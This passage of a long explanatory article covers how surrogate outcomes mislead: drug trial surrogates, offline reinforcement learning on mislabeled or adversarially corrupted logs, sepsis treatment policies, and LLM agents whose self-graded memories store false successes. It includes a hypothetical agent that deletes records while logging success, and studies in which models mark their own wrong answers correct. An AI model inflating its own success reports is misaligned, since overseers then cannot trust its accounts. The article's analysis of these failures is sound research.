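The third situation can arise without any side effect, when a treatment improves the surrogate in cases where that matters little and worsens it where it matters a lot. Suppose, in a variation on the disk example, that clearing an alert never hurts anyone, and that 900 of 1,000 alerts come from test machines and 100 from machines that serve customers. A new fix clears 90 more alerts on the test machines and 10 fewer on the customer machines. The log shows 80 more successes, but customers suffer 10 more outages.

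### Comparing trials instead of patients

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether patients with a better surrogate result do better later, which researchers can check with any set of patient records. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more, and checking this requires a collection of randomised trials.

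In breast cancer, one surrogate outcome predicts how patients fare much better than it predicts how well treatments work. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and they have a "complete response" if no invasive cancer is left when doctors operate. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of recurrence, other such events or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses accounted for only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on these later events (R² = 0.03).

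Critics objected that 12 trials were too few, that the treatments differed widely and that the analysis mixed several types of tumour. These are fair reasons to doubt the 0.03. Some critics also argued that the strong link across patients was enough to accept the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this argument. Even if the evidence across trials is weak, a link across patients doesn't show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome.

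Complete response and survival can also fail to match for a reason unrelated to side effects. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response. If that treatment works, a drug with fewer complete responses can end up with the same survival as a drug with more. Something similar would happen if engineers stepped in whenever an alert failed to clear. They would help with the agent's logged failures but not its false successes, so a logged failure would do less harm than the log suggests.

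Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses drugs for the public insurance system, uses evidence from trials to decide whether a surrogate is valid. It treats a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72), and as invalid if the upper end is at most 0.7 (an R² of about 0.49). In all other cases, validity remains unclear. The table applies these thresholds to the examples that Buyse and colleagues discuss, but leaves out the quality of each analysis, which the institute also considers.

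| Surrogate and true outcome | Trials (patients) | R² across trials (95% interval) | By the German thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response for event-free survival, operable breast cancer | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) | Invalid |
| Disease-free survival for overall survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Unclear |
| Progression-free survival for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | Valid |
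| The same, in a more recent analysis | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Unclear |

The only surrogate that passed validation later became a weaker predictor of survival. During the earlier colorectal trials, doctors had few other drugs to offer once a tumour had started growing again, so the time until it grew largely determined how long the patient lived. Better second treatments weakened that link. A surrogate can therefore stop being valid even if its definition and measurement stay the same.

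A new type of drug raises a similar problem, because it may have side effects that the older drugs lacked. Suppose a company checked whether each of a dozen kinds of fix had lost any records, then compared the fixes' clearing rates with their true worth. If none of the twelve deleted anything, clearing rates might correlate almost perfectly with true worth, but the comparison would still be useless for judging a fix that deletes records.

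### How a strong correlation can still mislead

Even a high R² doesn't rule out harm. The model that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use predicts a new treatment's effect from earlier trials:

expected effect on the outcome = average effect on the outcome + slope × (effect on the surrogate − average effect on the surrogate).

The true effect can still differ from this prediction, and the chance of harm is the chance that the true effect is below zero. That chance depends on both R² and how large the benefits usually are.

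For example, suppose that the true effects of earlier treatments varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a new treatment has exactly the average effect on the surrogate. If the average benefit is 2 points and R² is 0.85, the chance that the new treatment does harm is about 0.5%. If the average benefit is only half a point, the chance rises to 26% with the same R². If the average benefit is 5 points, the chance is about 0.6% even when the surrogate predicts almost nothing (an R² of 0.03), because treatments of this kind nearly always work.

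A surrogate is thus most dangerous when used to choose between actions whose true benefits are small or uncertain, as they are for many new drugs. The calculation also assumes that the new treatment resembles the old ones, so using it wouldn't have protected anyone from a drug with an unfamiliar side effect.

Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, of which 107 used a surrogate as their main outcome. Only about a third of those discussed whether the surrogate had been validated. They also cite an analysis in which trials with surrogate outcomes reported treatment effects 46% larger, on an odds-ratio scale, than trials with outcomes that matter directly to patients, though the true figure could be as low as 5% or as high as 104%. Even when a surrogate correctly shows that a treatment helps, it can exaggerate the benefit and make the treatment look worth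 its risks when it isn't.

In intensive care, the choice of surrogates is a problem. Verghis and colleagues found 294 different outcomes in 58 studies, not counting deaths and quality of life. Some studies measured the length of stay in intensive care for all patients and others only for survivors. When all patients are counted, a treatment that killed patients quickly would shorten the average stay.

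### What surrogates save

Surrogates are useful mainly because they save time. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. Waiting for deaths would delay a good drug by years, and some patients who could have benefited from it would die. Disease-free survival has a strong record as a surrogate in this setting, although it narrowly misses the German threshold, and Buyse and colleagues reasonably recommend that trials keep using it. It has also worked well in colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, for drugs given after surgery.

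These measures are closer to the true outcome than the ones that failed so badly in CAST and the torcetrapib trial. Disease-free survival counts deaths as well as recurrences, so a drug that killed patients early would score worse on it. The extra heartbeats measured in CAST and the cholesterol levels measured in the torcetrapib trial could improve in a patient who was about to die.

Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate for stroke because several kinds of drug lower it by different routes and prevent strokes, so a shared side effect is unlikely to explain the benefit. But that evidence concerns people whose blood pressure is too high. It didn't make blood pressure a safe guide to treating septic shock, where the aim was to raise it.

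Under accelerated approval, the FDA can allow a drug onto the market sooner because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must still demonstrate that benefit to get full approval. Similarly, a log could keep a success label provisional until someone has checked for later harm. In both cases, harm can occur before the check is finished, because patients are already taking the drug and the agent is already repeating the action.

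The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer on these terms. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous, because the trials don't show that drugs that produce complete responses in more patients lead to longer survival. They still find it defensible in the clinic, because the response helps a doctor decide whether a particular patient needs stronger treatment after surgery. But they want randomised trials to test such decisions too. An engineer can similarly use an alert that hasn't cleared to see which disk to look at now, even if the share of alerts that cleared is a poor way to choose between deleting files and enlarging disks.

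## Learning a policy from a fixed log, with hospital records as the test case

An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning can learn only from the log, even about actions that hardly anyone took. It can't run a trial and count the deaths, as researchers could when they doubted a drug's surrogate outcome.

### Estimating values from old entries

Most offline methods estimate a value for each action in each situation:

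value of an action = expected reward + discount factor × expected value of the next situation.

In the invented disk example, each alert is a separate decision, so the last term drops out. The value of each action is then its average logged reward, which is 0.98 for deleting old files (A) and 0.90 for enlarging the disk (B).

Averages based on a few entries are unreliable, and picking the highest average makes this worse. Suppose the log also contains ten unusual fixes, each tried twice, and each really works 60% of the time. Each has a 36% chance of a perfect record, so there is a 99% chance that at least one has one. A learner that picks the highest average will almost certainly choose such a fix, with an estimated success rate of 100% instead of 60%. In tasks with many steps, the inflated estimate also raises the estimates for the actions that lead up to that fix. An ordinary reinforcement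 learner would soon use the fix and lower its estimate after a failure, but an offline learner gets no new outcomes to correct the estimate.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains that some methods keep the policy close to the log, while others ignore rare actions or subtract a penalty. One common penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is how many times the log records the action in that situation. The random error of an average shrinks at the same rate, so if the penalty is large enough, the action's true value is very probably higher than the reduced estimate. With a penalty of exactly 1/√n, the estimate for a fix that succeeded in two out of two tries falls from 1 to about 0.29, and the learner no longer chooses it.

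### How pessimism can favour a false success

Suppose the disk log contains 900 deletions and 100 enlargements.

| Invented figures | A: delete old files | B: enlarge the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the log | 900 | 100 |
| Logged success rate | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, 1/√n | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Pessimistic value | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| True worth | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Pessimism nearly doubles A's lead, from 0.08 to 0.15. The penalty correctly reflects that 900 entries give a more precise estimate of the success rate than 100, but it doesn't depend on whether a success label accounts for the harm.

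If the counts were reversed, A would still lead, 0.88 to 0.87. B leads only if A accounts for fewer than 79 of the 1,000 entries. In a log ten times as large with the same proportions, the penalties are about a third as large, and A leads again. Pessimism therefore protects the company from deletions only while they are rare and the log is small. Once A leads, an agent that acts on its learned policy and retrains on the resulting entries will add more deletions to the log, which shrinks A's penalty further.

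Correct rewards might not fix the ranking immediately. If destroyed records count as −10, rewards range from −10 to 1, and the penalty normally grows with that range. A penalty of 11/√n gives A a value of 0.11 and B a value of −0.20, so the learner still prefers A, the worse action. About a hundred more uses of B would put it first, whereas no number of extra uses would do so with the original labels.

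### When wrong rewards do no damage

Li and colleagues found that offline learning can also work surprisingly well with useless rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents, many on logs of simulated robots. In some runs they replaced every reward with zero or a random number, and in others they reversed the sign of every reward. The table shows scores for ATAC, a pessimistic method, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, and the half-cheetah is a running robot whose recordings always last 1,000 steps.

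| Robot and source of the log | Policy that made the log | Copying the log | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one middling policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Half-cheetah, middling and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

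On the first hopper log, agents trained with wrong rewards did better than agents trained with the true ones, and much better than the policy that had produced the log. Even with reversed rewards, which penalised moving forward and staying upright, the hopper stayed up for an average of 998 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 under the original policy.

This happens because recording stopped whenever the hopper fell, so the log has no data from after a fall. A pessimistic learner gives low values to anything outside the log, so it avoids falling whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". In this log, the runs that lasted longest had also gone furthest, so staying within the data was enough to produce good behaviour.

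The other rows show the limits. The second hopper log came from many different policies, so it contains several ways of staying upright, and the agent needs good rewards to tell which is best. The half-cheetah's recordings all have the same length, so staying inside the data amounts to imitation. Imitation works well if the log comes from an expert, but not if it mixes expert and mediocre runs.

Not every offline method performs well with wrong rewards. Conservative Q-learning, a popular one, scored 80 on the varied hopper log with true rewards, but between 2 and 8 with wrong ones. The good results also benefited from how the researchers chose the degree of pessimism. For each log and type of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. A company with wrong labels couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know the true scores.

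### The condition that a common harmful action breaks

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well with wrong rewards if four conditions hold:

- The wrong rewards stay between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy can keep acting without ever leaving the situations and actions in the log.
- Letting a policy leave the log slightly more often doesn't suddenly allow it to earn much more of the wrong reward. The log also covers the policy that earns the most of that reward while staying inside.
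- The log has a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays inside it and nearly maximises the wrong reward is also within a small distance ε of the best policy by the true reward.

With enough data, the learned policy then falls short of the best one by little more than ε, and it rarely leaves the log.

The disk log meets the first three conditions but fails the positive bias condition. Its labels are 0 or 1, and a policy of always deleting files stays inside the log, which contains 900 deletions. But that policy earns the most logged reward, and its true value is 0.42 below that of always enlarging the disk. So ε must be at least 0.42, and the guarantee allows the full loss.

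If the company had banned deletions from the start, the log would contain only enlargements, and the condition would hold for any labels, even reversed ones. Li and colleagues expect many real logs to have a positive bias, because qualified people produced them or someone intervened before a disaster. That is plausible for harms that operators can foresee, but in the disk example nobody intervened because nobody knew which records mattered.

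Before training on the hopper logs with wrong rewards, the researchers also had to remove the entries in which the robot fell. Otherwise, an agent could have kept to the logged behavior by falling over and staying on the ground. Deletions in the disk log are like those falls, except that the company has no label identifying the harmful ones.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues took 16 tasks with separate labels for safety violations, removed every entry with a violation, and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. ATAC kept within the safety limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task, but on some of the others it exceeded the limit several times over. These preliminary results, from three runs per task, suggest that removing harmful entries is a reasonable precaution when somebody has recorded the harm. If the company with the disk log already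 suspected that deletion was a problem, it could remove all deletions, including harmless ones, and a pessimistic learner would then avoid deleting files.

### Guarantees for partly corrupted logs

Other researchers have asked how much damage a limited number of bad entries can do. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) imagine an adversary who reads the finished log and rewrites any share ε of its entries, including the situations, actions and rewards. They prove that the worst-case loss is at least proportional to

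d × H × ε,

where H is the number of steps in a task and d is the number of features that describe a situation and action. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation and action, d is the number of such pairs.

The loss grows with d because an adversary can concentrate on whatever the log covers least. An adversary who rewrote 50 of the 1,000 entries in the disk log could change B's success rate by 50 percentage points, but A's by less than 6. If a thousand pairs are equally common, an adversary can replace all the data on one of them by rewriting 0.1% of the log.

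More data doesn't remove this loss, because ε is a share of the log. If the log covers everything well, Zhang and colleagues' method limits the loss without needing a value for ε. Otherwise, the method adds a pessimism penalty that depends on ε, so someone has to supply ε or a close upper limit.

They also prove that every learner needs it. Suppose 20% of a log's entries are for one action, with a 75% success rate, and the rest are for another action, with a 50% success rate. The log may be accurate, or the first action may really succeed 25% of the time and somebody may have changed half of its entries, a tenth of the log, from failures to successes. The log looks the same in both cases. A learner that does well on accurate logs has to choose the first action, which is badly wrong in the second case.

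This is the corruption result most relevant to false successes, because the corruption consists of marking one action's failures as successes. A ten-minute time limit on the label can have the same effect without an adversary.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, assume a limit on the total amount of corruption, ζ, instead of on the number of bad entries. Their adversary alters rewards and next states during data collection. For a log of n runs and a model that is linear in d features, the extra loss from corruption is proportional to dζ/n, which matches the best possible rate. The learner again has to know ζ.

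This loss disappears with more data if ζ grows more slowly than the log. A sensor fault repaired after a week would meet that condition. In the disk example, the logged value of each deletion is 0.5 too high on average, so 900 deletions contribute 450 to ζ. Another 1,000 entries in the same proportions add another 450, so ζ/n stays at 0.45 however long the company collects data.

Ye and colleagues' method gives less weight to entries that are unlike the rest of the log, because there are few similar entries to offset an error in them. On three simulated robots with corrupted logs, its average score was about twice that of a comparable method. But in the disk log the unusual entries are the enlargements, whose labels are accurate, so this weighting wouldn't help.

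Their experiments also support the distinction between random and systematic errors. On the half-cheetah, SAC-N, an ordinary offline method, scored 7,358 when the researchers corrupted rewards at random and −56 when they chose the corruption to do damage. The new method scored 7,300 and 1,017. Random corruption can also do harm, though, and on a walking robot SAC-N failed with both kinds.

The most recent of these papers, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* by Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), considers logs that have more features than runs. An operations log that stores thousands of measurements for each alert could easily be like this. The earlier guarantees are useless for such logs because d, the number of features, is too large. Tran and colleagues assume that only s of the features matter, though nobody knows which ones, and that an adversary may rewrite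 a share ε of whole runs.

They find that the usual form of pessimism can become excessive in this setting, because it has to make every estimate low enough to be safe, whichever features turn out to matter. The penalties can become so large that the guarantee is worthless. Their alternative fixes a policy first and then cautiously estimates that policy's total reward from the starting situation. The limit on the loss from corruption is then proportional to √(sκε), where κ measures how poorly the log covers the best policy. Under the same assumptions, the earlier result has d in place of s. With 10,000 features (d), of which 10 matter (s), the new limit is about 32 times lower.

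The work is purely theoretical, and the method behind this limit takes too long to compute in general. A faster version replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which raises the value from 0.1 to 0.32 at 1% corruption, but it still includes a step that nobody knows how to do quickly.

| Paper | What an adversary may change | What the learner must know | How the guaranteed loss grows |
|---|---|---|---|
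| Zhang and colleagues | Any part of a share ε of entries, after collection | ε, unless the log covers everything well | With √ε, or with ε if coverage is good |
| Ye and colleagues | Rewards and next states, during collection, up to a total of ζ | ζ | With ζ/n |
| Tran and colleagues | A share ε of whole runs, after collection | ε, unless the log covers everything well | With √ε, and with the number of features that matter |

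These limits hold for any pattern of errors, so they are too pessimistic for a log whose errors are scattered at random. The worst case is more realistic when a label misses the harm from one particular action. But a company that doesn't know about the harm can't estimate ε or ζ, and if it knew enough to do so, it could correct deletion's value directly.

### When correct labels still mislead

A log can mislead a learner even if every label is right. In a variation on the disk example, both fixes are harmless, and each clears 99% of alerts on quiet machines and 80% on busy ones. Engineers make 90% of their deletions on quiet machines and 90% of their enlargements on busy ones. The log then records 97% of deletions and 82% of enlargements as successes.

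This is confounding, in which something affects both the choice of action and the result. If the log records which machines are busy, the learner can compare the two fixes on similar machines, and the difference disappears. If the engineers judged how busy a machine was by eye and didn't record it, more entries won't help. Pessimism won't help either, because the log covers both fixes well.

Hospital records are heavily confounded because doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient looks. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of the models learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and as a result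 they died less often than other patients.

The model was trained on correct labels, and its prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who should receive that care would have been dangerous, because it would have sent people with asthma home. The researchers had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they chose not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what similar rules it contained.

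Pessimism might have helped here. If the log had recorded intensive care as an action, it would have contained very few patients with asthma who went without it. A pessimistic learner would therefore have given a low value to sending such patients home and followed the doctors instead. The survival instinct is most useful in cases like this, where the doctors' good judgment has kept the dangerous choice rare in the data.

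The cost-based risk score mentioned earlier went wrong because its label, cost, differed from the outcome that mattered. Health systems used the score, which predicted how much each patient would cost, to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 18% to 47%.

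The model predicted cost accurately, so better training on the same label would not have removed the disparity. The problem would be worse in a log used to choose treatments, because a patient who gets no treatment costs little, and a learner that treated low cost as a sign of health could record neglect as a success.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a harder test because doctors have to adjust treatment repeatedly. They give fluids and drugs called vasopressors to raise blood pressure, and may later need to remove excess fluid before it injures organs, as *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* explains. A dose that helps in the first few hours can cause harm days later. Some treatments are better than others on average, but a doctor can't always tell which is better when choosing one.

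Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for these choices, the AI Clinician, on intensive-care records. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with a new decision every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than doctors had given. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

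The reward was much better than a surrogate such as blood pressure because it counted deaths from any cause, over a period long enough to include many delayed ones. It still left out other harms, since survival with failing kidneys scored the full 100.

The main weakness was the comparison with doctors. A doctor who gives an unusually high dose may have noticed that the patient is getting worse in a way the records don't show. Such patients are more likely to die, so departing from the policy's recommendation will look dangerous even if the higher dose helped. The low death rate among patients whose treatment matched the policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy would save lives.

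Estimating the value of a new policy from old records also requires many patients. The usual method gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Suppose doctors make a decision every four hours for three days, or 18 decisions in all. If they agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each decision, only 0.8^18, or about 1.8%, of patients receive matching treatment throughout. A database of 10,000 patients then contains about 180 such patients, and a few unusual survivors among them can change the estimate.

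*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), co-written by several of the AI Clinician's developers, raises both problems: whether the learner has all the information that influenced the doctors, and how much of the data bears on the new policy. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the doses recommended for individual patients and disputed that the AI Clinician had learned an optimal treatment.

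### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still training sepsis policies on old records, with newer methods and for more treatments. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes policy learning as one of three approaches to managing fluids, alongside forecasting how much a patient will need and predicting whether fluid will help. Forecasting carries less of this risk, but it can also repeat doctors' habits. A model trained on how much fluid doctors gave predicts how much they will give, which may differ from what the patient needs.

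Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used hospital records to learn daily doses of steroids, whose benefit in sepsis is disputed. They trained the policy on one large database with conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that should avoid doses doctors rarely gave, and tested it on another. Testing on a second database helps check that the policy doesn't depend on one hospital's habits, but it can't rule out confounding. If doctors in both databases gave steroids mainly to patients who looked worse, both would contain the same misleading pattern.

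Some studies estimate large benefits. *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* cites a fluid-dosing policy that its developers estimated would reduce average SOFA scores, a measure of organ failure, by 23.71%. Such estimates aren't precise to two decimal places. The score is also a surrogate for survival, so even an exact estimate wouldn't show whether fewer patients would die.

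The policy in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* improves on the early work by having a broader goal. It recommends fluids and vasopressors during surgery, and is designed both to prevent low blood pressure and to reduce kidney injury afterwards. Almost one in five patients has a kidney injury after major surgery, so these injuries are common enough to learn from.

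The prospective evidence is better for sepsis alerts, which warn doctors about a patient but leave the treatment to them. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of an alert called TREWS covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The same review reports that Epic's widely used sepsis model caught only 33% of cases in an independent test, and that 88% of its alerts were false.

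The TREWS result comes from real use, which makes it more persuasive than an estimate from old records. But doctors decided which alerts to act on, so patients whose alerts got a prompt response may have differed in other ways from those whose alerts did not. For example, prompt responses may have been more common on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway. The result also concerns an alert system, so it is not evidence for a policy that chooses doses.

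A stronger test would be to randomly choose which patients' doctors see the policy's advice, then count deaths in both groups. The disk company could easily do something similar by choosing between the two fixes at random for a few hundred alerts on machines with good backups. Randomizing would remove the confounding from those entries, but it would reveal the destroyed records only if somebody also followed up on the deleted files.

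## Agents that copy wrong records from memory

An agent that searches its memory can copy a bad action the day after storing it, and each copy adds another entry to the memory. Offline reinforcement learning changes an agent only when someone retrains it.

### The memory cycle

In the invented disk example, the agent deletes old files and stores the run as a success. When another disk fills up, it retrieves that run, does much the same thing and stores the result, usually as another success. An engineer who looks up past incidents follows the same steps, but more slowly.

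Even memories of correctly completed tasks can make an agent less safe. When the agent stores its runs, 49 of every 1,000 deletions enter its memory as false successes. The other 931 logged successes encourage the agent to delete files just as much, because they show the same action with the same label. Even if an engineer could find and remove all 49 false successes, the remaining records would still encourage deletion.

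Copying can make an action that is already common in memory even more common. Suppose the agent retrieves five records, effectively at random from its memory, and takes the action that appears in most of them. If 60% of the records are deletions, it deletes files in 68% of new cases. Storing those runs raises the share of deletions. When the share reaches 70%, the agent deletes files in 84% of cases, and at 80%, in 94%. A memory that began with mostly enlargements would drift towards enlargement, the better action. But if the agent stores only runs logged as successes, it keeps 98% of deletions and 90% of enlargements, which tilts the memory towards deletion.

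The label often comes from the agent too. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that turns past runs into tips. When nobody has recorded whether a run succeeded, the system infers the outcome from the agent's own reflections, such as whether the agent recognised an error. If two tips conflict, the one from a successful run takes precedence. An agent that never noticed the missing records would have no error to reflect on, so the system would treat its run as a success and favour its tip about deleting files.

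### Four rules for what to store

Xiong and colleagues measured how much the choice of what to store matters for three agents. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network from its traffic data. Each agent started with 100 or 180 worked examples and then handled between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under one of four storage rules.

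| What the agent stored | Health records, correct | Driving, successful | Network attacks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. The strict filter worked best in every case, but it needs the correct answers, which the researchers used in place of a human reviewer.

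The model filter had mixed results. For health records, the filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished, yet the agent was more than twice as accurate as when it stored everything. Still, at least 58% of the new records were wrong, since the filter accepted 1,781 and the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. The driving agent's filter was a separate judgment by a language model. At least 24% of the records it accepted were wrong, and the agent did worse than with fixed memory.

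The difference probably arose because the driving agent started with correct paths from real drives, which its own paths diluted. The health-records agent did badly with its 100 starting examples, so it had more to gain from new ones that resembled the task, even if many were wrong.

All three agents tended to produce similar outputs for similar tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This tendency lets an agent reuse good records, but it also spreads the errors in bad ones. To isolate the harm from bad records, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected paths. Under the two looser rules, the gap grew as the agent handled more tasks, as expected from error propagation, in which a wrong path leads to another wrong path that the agent also stores. Under the strict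 rule, the gap gradually closed.

The researchers also tried removing a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. When they judged results against correct answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63% to 68%. When the language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 61% to 53%, apparently because it misjudged runs, which sometimes led to good records being removed. In the disk example, this rule would never remove the record of a deletion, because 98% of the runs that copied it would also be logged as successes.

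Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Xiong and colleagues saw similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are also from 2024. Today's agents would make fewer errors on the same tasks, so the accuracies are a poor guide to how well they perform.

### How far the errors build up

Newer models still accept many of their own mistakes. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not establish the correct answers in the same way for each model.

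They also worked out where the cycle settles. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong, and e₀ the agent's error rate when none are. The model assumes that

error rate = e₀ + κp,

where κ measures how strongly wrong records affect behaviour. The share of new trusted records that are wrong then depends on this error rate and on how often the grader accepts wrong and right results, just as it does for any language-model judge.

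Asadolahi and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.38 on database questions. A hypothetical agent with this κ gets 20% of its tasks wrong with a clean memory, and every right result and 90% of wrong ones get a success label. After one round, 18% of its trusted records are wrong. If each round's trusted records replace the previous memory, that share rises to 25%, then 27%, and settles at 29%, where the agent gets 31% of its tasks wrong. If only 10% of wrong results got a success label, the error rate would settle at 21%.

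Even if a search ignores the success labels and ranks records by similarity alone, an agent that sees the label next to each record will still put more trust in those wrongly marked as successes.

Regrading the memory with a stronger model helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, the correlation between stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32. It reached 0.81 when the checker looked up outside evidence. GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same answers as Haiku. For the disk log, having a second model read the same transcript is likewise a poor substitute for asking the files' owners.

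A self-graded memory can still be better than none. An agent with a self-graded memory answered 54.0% of the database questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for an agent without memory. Lowering the scores of suspicious records raised accuracy to 56.9%. In this case, the wrong labels prevented more than half of the gain that a memory could have provided.

### Rules that return after deletion

Many agents also write down general rules, since a rule is shorter than a full trajectory and can apply to more tasks. A faulty rule is harder to remove than a faulty record because the agent follows the rule, stores the resulting trajectories, and later infers the same rule from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

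Suppose the disk agent writes the rule "when a disk is full, delete files older than 90 days" and follows it for 50 alerts. An engineer then finds and deletes the rule. The 50 trajectories remain in memory, 49 of them logged as successes, and an agent that looks for a pattern in them will probably write the rule again. The agent may also have already derived other rules from those trajectories, and deleting the first rule doesn't remove the others. To find those other rules, the engineer would need a record of which rules were in the agent's context during each run.

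A memory kept as one running text has a similar problem. Wrong claims can survive each time the agent rewrites its notes, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls self-consistency bias.

Wang and colleagues propose storing the trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, their agent retrieves similar trajectories and either uses them directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards when the task is finished. The guidance can copy what successful runs did, set out a broader strategy based on them, or warn against the mistakes of failed runs. A selector chooses between these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks.

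They compared this design with three others on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new ones. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
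| Trajectories and rules | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

With four existing agent methods added to the comparison, the new design came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions were with Gemma 4. Reflexion, an older method, did slightly better on the chores (98.0% against 97.3%), and keeping both trajectories and rules did slightly better on the science tasks (56.3% against 54.1%). The science score varied by several points between repeated runs.

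In a more direct test, the only difference was whether the agent kept its guidance afterwards. Agents did better in all four cases when they discarded it. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of the chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it, while Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3 to 7 points from discarding it. Stored rules could lower success even when GPT-5.5 screened them first. Screening improved a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks, but adding the screened rules to the new design lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

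These results are good evidence for discarding rules in such tasks, but weaker evidence that errors reproduce in the way Wang and colleagues describe. Stored rules could also do badly because they were too general for the next task. The researchers traced which rules descended from which, and flagged a rule if runs that retrieved it succeeded less often than other runs. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. But some rules may have been flagged only because the agent retrieved them on harder tasks, and the researchers don't give the number of rules in each group.

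The design also relies on accurate outcomes, which the simulated tasks provided. In the disk example, the agent would retrieve deletions logged as successes and write the bad rule again for every alert. A remedy in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also relies on accurate outcomes. It has the model link each lesson to a decision in the trajectory and to a later event showing that the decision was necessary for success. This should remove lessons with no basis in the run, but a lesson about deleting files has a basis because the alert cleared after the deletion.

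### Lessons from good and bad luck

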